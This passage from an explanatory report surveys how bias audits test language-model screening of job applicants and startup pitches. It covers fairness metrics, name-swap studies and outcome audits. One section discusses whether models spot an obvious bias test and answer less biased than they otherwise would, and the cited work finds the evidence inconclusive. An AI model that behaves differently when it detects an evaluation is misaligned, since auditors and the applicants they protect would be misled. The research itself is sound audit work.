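# Auditing language models that screen job applicants and startups for bias, and why developers often skip the audit

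## How language models screen people and companies, and what a bias audit measures

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue, summarise and respond to text. Employers use these models to read job applications, and venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, use them to read founders' pitches. A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters people or companies before a human looks closely at them. The provider is the firm that serves the language model, the vendor is the firm that builds a screening tool on it, and the deployer is the employer or fund that uses the tool. One firm can have two of these roles, as when a fund builds its own tool.

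Bias, loosely, means that a tool's answers differ between groups of people, such as men and women, for reasons unrelated to the job or the investment. A bias audit tests for this. The loose definition covers several exact ones, which can contradict each other. There is a lot of research on bias in hiring, and there are some audit laws. Investment has little of either, so claims about bias in funds' tools often rest on how closely those tools resemble recruiters' tools.

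### From application to shortlist

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides résumé screening into five stages. First, software extracts employers, dates and degrees from the résumé's free-form layout. Second, it turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and does the same with the job description. Third, it scores how closely the two lists match, often by cosine similarity. If each list is treated as an arrow, this score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Fourth, the tool ranks all applicants by score and shortlists those above a cutoff. Fifth, a recruiter reads the shortlist and decides.

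Errors at one stage carry over to the next. If the parser misses a job because the résumé has an unusual two-column layout, every later stage uses a work history with a gap in it.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats structuring, embedding and ranking by cosine similarity as the typical core of a candidate-matching system. Some newer designs give a language model the job description and the résumé in a single prompt that asks for a rating. Punzi and colleagues point out that this merges extraction, representation and scoring into one opaque step, whereas the old keyword-overlap systems were easier to follow.

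A model can show bias at one stage of screening and almost none at another. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ranking and summarising separately, since recruiters often read a model's summary in place of the résumé. They put names typical of Black and white men and women on otherwise identical résumés. For the summaries, up to 20% of their statistical comparisons (of tone, reading ease and so on) showed a difference by race, and at most 3% by gender. Rankings were far less stable, and a résumé in the top five dropped out 46% of the time on average when its name was changed. But changes that carried no demographic signal, such as a few typing errors, sometimes moved résumés about as much. Part of the effect was therefore general instability, and an auditor who had compared only Black and white names would have attributed all of it to racial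 bias.

A model's screening decisions also depend on the form of answer it is asked to give. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, asking for the verdict in six forms, including pass or fail, a numerical score, a rubric of separate qualifications and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected real differences in qualification better than pass/fail verdicts did. In the two-candidate comparisons, the winner depended significantly on which résumé came first. Name bias was small or absent in all four models. Such results apply to a model with a particular prompt and output format, so a vendor that switches from scores to pairwise comparisons needs to test its tool again.

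Startup pitches are screened in a similar way. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a tool in use at the British fund manager Sapphire Capital Partners. An analyst uploads the pitch deck as a PDF, software extracts the text, and a language model fills in a profile with the company's sector, stage, revenue band and location, and the founders and their roles. The tool looks the company up in the UK company register and runs up to ten web searches, including some on the founders. The model then rates six categories from 0 to 100, and ordinary code adjusts and combines the scores. Four of the categories are factual, and the code caps the score of any of these for which the model found no outside support. It accepts changes from a second model call only if they lower a score. It then computes a weighted average in which founders have a weight of 2, vision has a weight of 1, and market,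 finances, traction and differentiation have a weight of 1.5 each. Ten extra points for the founders therefore add 2.2 points to the total, compared with 1.1 for vision. The tool can automatically reject a pitch whose total falls below a threshold the fund sets, but only a human can approve one.

Other designs also give the investor arguments. In *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026), the model gathers facts about a startup, writes arguments for and against investing, and keeps the most convincing ones after a simulated debate.

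In both hiring and investing, human review comes at the end, which limits what it can correct. Reviewers may never see applicants who fall below the cut-off, and the tool's assessments can influence how they judge the rest. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI help chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

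### How the past gets into the score

History influences a screening tool through the model's training text, any past decisions supplied as examples or labels, and the rubric (the list of criteria and their weights).

Conventional machine-learning tools for hiring need an employer's ratings of earlier applicants before they can score new ones. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a language model does not need these ratings, because its general training is enough to produce a plausible rating from a short instruction. The model still relies on historical data, but that data comes from society at large rather than from the employer.

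Screening systems are often given past decisions explicitly. The prompt for the résumé screener in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) contains evaluation criteria and a few labelled résumés. The venture prediction system in *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) shows the model four similar past companies and five entries from the lead investor's résumé, because predictions improved sharply up to about that number. A component of DealsFlow can shift the model's estimate for a new company by up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how similar past investments fared. This component is deployed, but Tang and Carson did not evaluate it.

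The rubric can also be biased, because people wrote it. Sapphire's investment committee agreed on the DealsFlow weights, and the heavy weight on founders matches survey evidence about how venture capitalists already decide. If investors tend to rate founders more highly when they resemble earlier founders, doubling the weight on founders also doubles the effect of that preference on the score.

These routes can introduce different faults, which call for different tests. The simplest is a biased label. If a firm's recruiters used to pass over applicants with a two-year career gap, most of them mothers, a tool that treats "invited to interview" as the mark of quality will learn to penalise gaps. It will also look accurate when the firm checks it against the same records. Labels from job platforms are even harder to interpret. Zhao and Wei (2026) note in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*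 that behavioural data mix up exposure (who saw the advertisement), preference (who wanted the job) and qualification (who could do it).

Even accurate labels exist only for the people whom the firm hired or the fund backed, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered it while consulting for a company that was exploring automated small loans. When the AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer had granted, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But there was no repayment record to check when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have granted. A fund has the same problem with the founders it rejects, since it never learns what they would have done with its money. Records of the companies it did back can also mislead if the tool scores them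 with information from after the decision (look-ahead bias).

Under-representation makes this worse. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm that, according to MIT Sloan, rejected roughly 95% of candidates at the first résumé screen. A conventional statistical model (not a language model) that learned from the firm's hiring outcomes would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 9.4% to 4.2%. The firm would eventually have hired an estimated 32% of the people this model selected, compared with 10% of those selected by human recruiters. A second model, which gave extra credit to applicants about whom the data were uncertain, reached an estimated 27% and would have raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviews to 24.3%. The conventional model favoured groups with long track records, and because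 it rarely selected people from groups with short ones, it had little chance to learn how good they were.

Deleting race and sex from the file does not help much because the file still contains proxies, which are permitted features, such as a university or a career gap, that carry information about a protected trait. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave this as the reason a tool that ignores protected traits can still discriminate. Li and colleagues describe an Amazon résumé tool that marked applicants down for the word "women", as in the captain of a women's crew team. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and colleges from real applications for teaching jobs and could still predict the applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what was left.

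Language models bring in stereotypes from their training text, such as a link between a surname and a trade. The evidence is mixed on whether such links change decisions. In a review of research on India, Roy and colleagues cite work that documents caste stereotypes in model outputs and work that found dominant-caste names were shortlisted more often. They also cite an experiment in which swapping names in interview transcripts had no significant effect. The direction of bias can also vary. The models that Gaebler and colleagues tested in 2024 rated women moderately above men and generally rated minority candidates above white ones. The researchers suspect that the last phase of training, in which developers push a model towards desirable answers, can have effects that are hard to predict.

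### Four measures on one table

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a tool gives the same résumé a lower score under a Black-sounding name. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that selects one group much less often and isn't justified by the job, such as a rule against career gaps when gaps make no difference to the work.

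Measuring disparate impact requires arithmetic. In this example, a hypothetical tool gives each applicant a high or low score and advances those with high scores. "Qualified" applicants are those who would do the job well if hired, and we can stipulate who they are because the example is invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 320 |
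| High score, advanced | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified among the advanced | 400 | 160 |
| Low score, rejected | 500 | 800 |
| Qualified among the rejected | 100 | 160 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. In this example, the rate is 50% for group A and 20% for group B. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so group B's is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. That is well below 0.8, the threshold below which the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, calls for scrutiny.

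Equal opportunity, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires the tool to advance the same share of qualified candidates in each group. It advances 400 of the 500 in group A (80%) and 160 of the 320 in group B (50%), so it fails this test too. Calibration requires that candidates with the same score be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they are in. The tool meets this criterion perfectly, since 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are qualified in both groups.

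The vendor could raise the impact ratio by advancing 300 more people from group B, picked at random from the low scorers, of whom 60 would be qualified. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 50%. But only 220 of the 500 people advanced from group B would be qualified, or 44%, compared with 80% in group A. The tool would also still advance a smaller share of group B's qualified applicants, 69% compared with 80%. To raise that share to 80%, the vendor would have to advance 480 extra people instead of 300. Group B's selection rate would then be 68%, and group A's impact ratio would fall to 0.74, below the four-fifths threshold.

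A better tool would soften these numbers, but it could not abolish the conflict. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, derive it from an identity that holds within any group:

share of the advanced who are qualified × selection rate = share of the qualified whom the tool advances × base rate

The base rate is the share of the group that is qualified, 50% in group A and 32% in group B. Each side of the identity gives the share of the group that is qualified and was advanced. For group B, that is 0.80 × 0.20 on the left and 0.50 × 0.32 on the right, both equal to 0.16. The first three quantities determine the base rate, so when base rates differ between groups, at least one of the three must differ too.

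*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores without a cut-off. Its three requirements are calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if one of those conditions is approximately true. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that, with a single cut-off, error rates must differ if base rates differ and the same share of advanced applicants is qualified in each group. In the table, the tool wrongly advances 20% of group A's unqualified applicants and 6% of group B's.

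An auditor therefore has to choose a fairness measure based on the harm each kind of mistake does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that when a screening test triggers a second look, the error rate to equalise across groups may be the rate of missed positives, which amounts to equal opportunity. That fits a shortlist well, because wrongly rejected candidates get no further review, while those wrongly advanced are still interviewed. Hardt and colleagues object to equal selection rates as a goal because a firm could meet it by advancing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other.

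The deployer cannot see the whole table. Its records don't show that 260 of the people the tool rejected were qualified, so it cannot compute equal opportunity or check calibration among low scorers. The impact ratio needs only a count of who applied and who advanced, which makes it the practical measure, and New York City's audit law requires it. The base rates are also suspect. If "qualified" means "earlier managers rated this person well", and those managers underrated group B, then the figure of 320 reflects their bias, and a tool can be perfectly calibrated to that biased figure.

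None of these measures replaces validity, which is how well a score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A lottery that advanced 350 people from each group would have an impact ratio of 1 and would advance about 35% of the qualified applicants in both, but it would be useless for identifying them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many language models could not consistently select the résumé of the better-qualified candidate.

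### What makes a check a formal audit

The invented tool passes on calibration and fails on the impact ratio, so a developer who can choose the measure after seeing the results can report a pass by choosing calibration. This is why definitions of auditing require criteria fixed beforehand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against such criteria. It distinguishes between internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, external auditors, who are hired by it, and third parties, such as regulators or journalists, who are neither. In the strict sense, a formal bias audit is a documented test against criteria fixed beforehand, with a reported result. An internal team may run the test if people outside the organisation can examine it.

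Much of what is called testing falls short of a bias audit. Swapping a dozen names and looking for alarming results is sensible, but a developer who stops there has set no threshold and left no record for others to dispute. Benchmark scores are public and repeatable, but they usually measure something other than bias. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) compares nine language models on how well they predict founders' success from 9,000 anonymised profiles. A model could rank first and still miss most of the successful women, because an overall accuracy score averages over all founders. A policy statement, such as a promise of fair and inclusive hiring, contains no measurement.

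Punzi and colleagues turned the European Union's AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk, into a compliance checklist of 94 items with 488 guiding questions. Some of these call for evidence, such as a comparison of outputs across demographic groups. The reliability of the answers depends on the quality of the tests behind them.

### Paired tests and outcome audits

In a paired test, an auditor gives the model two files that are identical except for one signal, usually the name, and compares the answers. This tests whether the same applicant would have got a different result as a member of another group, so it bears most directly on disparate treatment. The auditor can run the test before the tool is used on real applicants, and can include many pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of Black and white profiles. An outcome audit compares the selection rates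 of real applicants by group to check whether the tool, as the deployer uses it, advances some groups less than others. A claim of disparate impact begins with such a difference.

Gaebler and colleagues ran both audits on the same 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. For the outcome audit, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 read each résumé and interview transcript and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, women, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than men and white applicants, although the estimates were imprecise. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and men and women did about equally well. When a 3 was enough, the differences nearly vanished. The impact ratio thus depended on a cut-off that the researchers were free to set, and at any cut-off it could not show whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their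 qualifications.

To separate these explanations, they made eight copies of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. Across eight models, female versions scored moderately higher than male ones, and Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than white ones. The copies had the same qualifications, so differences in merit could not explain these gaps.

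A paired test that found no bias would have proved less than one that found it. A tool that deletes names before scoring will pass any name-swap test, but it can still penalise career gaps or women's colleges. Removing names and pronouns from the Texas applications changed the impact ratios only slightly. An outcome audit detects the effect of such proxies, but it can't identify which feature is responsible, and it requires data on who belongs to which group. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported data, so they coded race and gender by hand from the interview videos.

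Funds face extra obstacles with both designs. A tool such as DealsFlow searches the web for the founders, so a changed name would bring back different pages, and the auditor has to keep the retrieved pages fixed when changing the name. Outcome audits of funds can have samples so small that one decision changes the result. If a fund advances 36 of 360 pitches from men and 4 of 40 from women, the impact ratio is 1. If it had advanced only 3 of the women's pitches, the ratio would be 0.75, which is below the four-fifths line.

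## Identical résumés with different names: a test of fourteen language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, published in June 2026, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan gave fourteen language models the same paired test. They modeled it on field experiments in which economists send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies, but a model took the employer's place. Because the applicants were invented, the researchers could create as many as the statistics required.

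The researchers used 6,006 advertisements for entry-level US jobs, matched to the firms in a 2022 field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. For each advertisement they built four pairs of candidate profiles, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The names came from lists that economists had used in earlier experiments.

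The researchers gave each model one profile at a time, with the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement but no description of the duties. They instructed it to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero so that the same input should always produce the same answer.

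### Counting the pairs that disagree

Only pairs with two different answers help show which group a model favours. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both profiles the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, only the profile with the white name got a yes 953 times, and only the one with the Black name did 443 times. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

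McNemar's test checks whether a split like this could be luck. If neither group had an advantage, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would fall on each side. With *b* for the disagreements that favour one group and *c* for those that favour the other, the test computes

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

For GPT-3.5-turbo this is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. If there were no real difference, the figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The four pairs that share an advertisement are not fully independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times and got a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

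Because the test uses only the disagreements, it needs many pairs. An auditor who ran 200 pairs on this model could expect about 12 disagreements, split roughly 8 to 4. The statistic would be 0.75, and the auditor would miss the bias.

A gap can also be certain but small. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of profiles overall, about 92% of those with white names and 90% of those with Black names. The impact ratio was 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. The gap looks larger when measured by rejections, because the model rejected profiles with Black names roughly a quarter more often than those with white names.

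As Gao and colleagues recount, Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment in Boston and Chicago found that résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over a base of 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found a gap of 1.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than 1.6 points, but the same gap in points is a greater relative disadvantage when callbacks are rare. The impact ratio in the 2004 experiment, the callback rate for Black names divided by the rate for white names, was about 0.67, so those employers disadvantaged Black applicants much more severely than a model that passes nearly every applicant.

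### After 2023 the gap reverses or disappears

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those gaps remain significant under the stricter threshold appropriate for testing fourteen models. The other four had no clear gap. A second test compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten of the other twelve favoured women, and two had no clear gap.

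The table lists ten of the models, with gaps in percentage points. "None" means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Year | Yes answers (race test) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 2.12 to white names | 1.92 to men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | none | 5.80 to women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 0.61 to Black names | 1.85 to women |
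| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | 3.01 to Black names | 0.84 to women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | none | 0.53 to women |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | none | 0.68 to women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 1.04 to Black names | 2.12 to women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 1.04 to Black names | 0.63 to women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | none | none |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 1.60 to Black names | 0.67 to women |

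A gap favoring Black or female names is as much an audit finding as the older gap favoring white and male names, since both are disparate treatment. The most striking case is Claude 3 Haiku, which would have passed an audit that tested only for race. It answered yes for about 28% of women and 22% of men with the same profiles, an impact ratio of roughly 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold.

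Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, the final phase of training, whose effects Gaebler and colleagues also found hard to predict. They propose that early models reproduced the preference for white names in their training text, later ones overcorrected, and the most recent have moved towards neutrality. The experiment did not test this hypothesis, but it fits the sequence of OpenAI models and would explain why the one model that favoured white names also favoured men. However, the panel contains only one model from 2023, so the evidence about the older generation comes from a single product. Size may matter too, since the smaller Llama model had the largest race gap of all and the larger one had none. Running the same profiles through one model before and after its post-training would test the hypothesis directly.

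GPT-oss-120b's answer differed with the name in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421. It also approved 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and the paper does not explain why. The names may be shifting individual decisions without favouring a group, or the answers may be unstable for some other reason. Running each profile twice under the same name would help to distinguish these explanations.

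### Other tests of the same generation

Studies of GPT-3.5 disagree, so a model's generation alone doesn't determine which candidates it favors. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The model gave women 0.45 points more than men, the opposite of the gender gap in the fourteen-model test. In the test by Gaebler and colleagues, GPT-3.5 also rated women and minority candidates somewhat higher.

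An and colleagues drew work histories, education and skills at random from 25,000 real résumés and then assigned names at random, so their résumés weren't identical. With so many résumés, the groups should be equally qualified on average, and this difference in method is unlikely to explain the contradiction. The question and the cut-off are more likely explanations. A model that answers yes for 91% of applicants can show bias only in its choice of the other 9%. When An and colleagues assumed a pass mark of 80, about 35% of their résumés passed, so their result concerns a different part of the applicant pool. At that mark, Black women were 1.7 percentage points and white women 1.4 points more likely to pass than comparable white men, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

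In those figures, Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white ones, because a bonus for Black women nearly cancelled a penalty for Black men. The race gaps in the fourteen-model test also combine men and women, so some of them could hide a similar split. This is worth checking because the same researchers report an extension to five models in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), where all five favoured women and most marked down Black men. The five included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which belong to the later generation.

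The same résumé and name can produce opposite results depending on what the model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 whether they would hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what pay to offer. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But five of the seven offered women less pay, although the gap across all industries was under three cents in the dollar. A vendor whose tool both shortlists candidates and suggests salaries would need to test the two functions separately.

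### Embedding models and the choice of names

The best-known result in the opposite direction comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, which tested three embedding models, a different kind of model that doesn't answer questions. They put names on 554 real résumés, measured how similar each résumé was to 571 job descriptions, and selected the closest 10% for each job. Every candidate had the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans, so only the first name indicated race.

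*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan's later account for the Brookings Institution, reports 27 tests for each trait, one for each combination of model and occupation. The models selected white names significantly more often in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favored men's names in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's names in 11.1%. They never favored Black men's names over white men's. These percentages count tests and don't measure the size of the gaps, so a model that preferred white names very slightly in every occupation would reach 100%.

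All three embedding models descend from Mistral-7B, a base model that had learned only to predict text, and their further training was mainly for search and similar tasks. The post-training hypothesis would predict a preference for white names in models with so little training in giving acceptable answers. But the result also depended on the list of names. The white names in the main test were about 5.5 times as common in a large sample of online text as the Black men's names, a ratio chosen to mirror the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan matched the frequencies differently, the group favored in most tests could change from white to Black. So some of the apparent racial preference may be a preference for familiar words. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22.2%.

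Names are only one way to signal a group, and other cues can produce different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) includes a résumé with no name, which most paired tests lack. One Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower when it carried a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it carried none. A test that compared only the named versions would have missed this penalty.

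### What the prompt adds

Most of these tests use a simple prompt, but an employer's prompt is likely to include details about the company. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias with simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate. They then added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the study's main results, which average over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, gaps reached 12 points. For some combinations of model, context and instruction, they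 reached 15. Every gap that appeared when these details were added favoured Black or female candidates.

Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page, a possible cause of the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained. They also searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender and found none, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. A recruiter who read the explanations for rejected candidates would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though comparing the decisions showed a clear gap.

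*Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 preprint, also tried to provoke bias, using weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and language about "culture fit". The race and gender gaps in the three models it tested stayed very small. It also included a positive control to check that the models could distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Without that check, a model that gives everyone the same score would look perfectly fair. The fourteen-model test has no such control, so its null results are less reassuring than the preprint's.

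The preprint did find a preference for candidates who appeared more experienced, mostly because of how the résumés were built. One of the three models, which has public weights, also reacted to a few explicit statements of minority status. Both the models and the prompts differ from those of Karvonen and Marks, so the two studies together cannot show whether newer models have become more robust or the later prompts were less likely to provoke bias. An employer can avoid this question by testing the exact prompt it uses, including the company description.

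### Rating one candidate or ranking several

A model can rate applicants one at a time or compare them side by side, and the choice may affect the direction of the bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) sorted earlier audits by this kind of difference, then tested its effect using requests for financial aid instead of job applications. The effects were all small. When fourteen models rated requests one at a time, they scored Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants higher than white claimants, with a difference of 0.09 points on a five-point scale for Black claimants. When the same models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants fell 0.067 places behind white claimants, while Black claimants had no advantage or disadvantage.

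Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different circumstances, equal splits became rare, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk rotated the circumstances among the groups, so they cannot explain the gap. One interpretation is that models detect an obvious bias test and produce less biased answers than they otherwise would. If so, bias is least likely to appear in a standard name-swap test, where only the names differ.

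Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and chose their main test in advance. The reversal did not appear, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. Black candidates still had a rating advantage, but it was about half the size Lukk had reported and was not significant. A larger follow-up sample ruled out a penalty in hiring rankings as large as the one for Asian claimants in the aid study. The lending and triage samples were too small to rule out a penalty of that size.

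The results also make it harder to conclude that models hide their bias when they notice a test. The models gave tied ranks to every set of applications that differed only in the name, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. A tie may simply be the sensible ranking for otherwise identical applications. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described even the hobby comparison as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so the experiment could not show whether they gave ties because they recognised a test or because the applications were equally strong.

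Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic effect on the same measure. Older models show stronger order effects. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of these effects, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8%. A ranking tool that always lists applicants in the order they applied would give some of them an advantage based on when they applied.

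Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false bias. When they reworded the instructions, Black candidates seemed to lose 0.32 points. But the Black and white names in that part of the experiment were on different applications, and when the researchers compared like with like, the difference fell to 0.01. An auditor who tests only a sample of the possible pairs of names and applications has to check that each group received the same mix of applications.

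### Bias in the summary that precedes the score

These studies all measure a decision, a score or a rank. Many tools instead summarize the résumé, and a recruiter or a second model judges the candidate from the summary. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated 982,656 of these summaries to test whether the applicant's name affects them. They used four models, mostly small and none recent, to summarize synthetic résumés with names typical of four racial groups and two genders. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job.

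The facts hardly changed with the name, and the assessments were similar on average. In a minority of cases, though, the wording shifted noticeably, especially in the three models with public weights. For one chief executive application, the version under an Asian woman's name mentioned the ability to direct staff, while the version under a Black man's name said the applicant had managed staff.

To find out whether such wording matters, the researchers had two models score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The summaries almost never contained the name, so any effect had to come from the wording. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same résumé under eight names differed by two points or more in 5.4% of cases when it judged the full résumé, 5.9% when it saw the complete four-sentence summary, and 14.0% when it saw only the sentence of assessment. No group consistently gained or lost,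 so an auditor who compared only group averages would have missed these differences.

Much of this instability has little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name caused a large shift in wording, running the model again with the same name also caused one, so the names mostly affected assessments that were already unstable. The result is still arbitrary for the applicant. Since a second run exposes most of these unstable assessments, an inexpensive safeguard could be to generate each summary twice and send the applicant to a human reviewer if the two differ widely, which requires no information about anyone's race or gender.

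### What a paired test leaves out

Even a large and careful name-swap test can detect only bias triggered by names. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal white ones. Several models then favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. A college also indicates prestige and region, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was the main cause. Auditors can swap colleges as well as names, but they can test only the proxies they think of beforehand.

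The fourteen-model test also leaves out the real applicant pool. Its Black and white profiles had the same qualifications by design, but an employer's applicants may differ by group in experience, education or the way they write. Only an outcome audit would show how those differences affect selection rates. The pool also determines how often a small bias changes a decision. A half-point penalty changes few outcomes if most applicants are clearly above or below the standard, but more if many are close to it.

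The employer chooses the pass mark. A yes-or-no prompt hides it inside the model, which is why the share of yes answers in the race test ranged from 13% to 91%. Scores make the pass mark visible, but changing it can still have unexpected effects. GPT-3.5 usually scored résumés in multiples of five, so raising the pass mark from 80 to 81 would have had almost the same effect as raising it to 85. A vendor's test at one pass mark therefore doesn't cover customers who set a different one.

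A test of the model alone also leaves out the recruiter, who may correct the model's bias or adopt it. In the University of Washington experiment described earlier, people who saw biased recommendations adopted the bias. Name-swap tests on startup founders have the same limitations, except that the person left out is an investment committee member rather than a recruiter.

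## Four million real applications: how an overall average hid bias in single jobs

An outcome audit needs records of real applicants, which vendors rarely release. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained such records from pymetrics, a vendor whose tool screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication but could not veto their findings.

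The tool scored applicants on how they played online games. It was not a language model, and the researchers warn that their results may not hold for résumé screening, so the rates below don't indicate how often a language model would disadvantage a group. The methods still apply, because any vendor with many customers has to decide how to combine results from different jobs and what to do about applicants whose race it doesn't know.

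### From games to recommendations

The 16 games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. For each job, the employer chose at least 50 people already doing it, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. A high score meant an applicant played like the current staff. The employer's past hiring thus defined a good candidate, much as it does when a language model's prompt includes labelled résumés.

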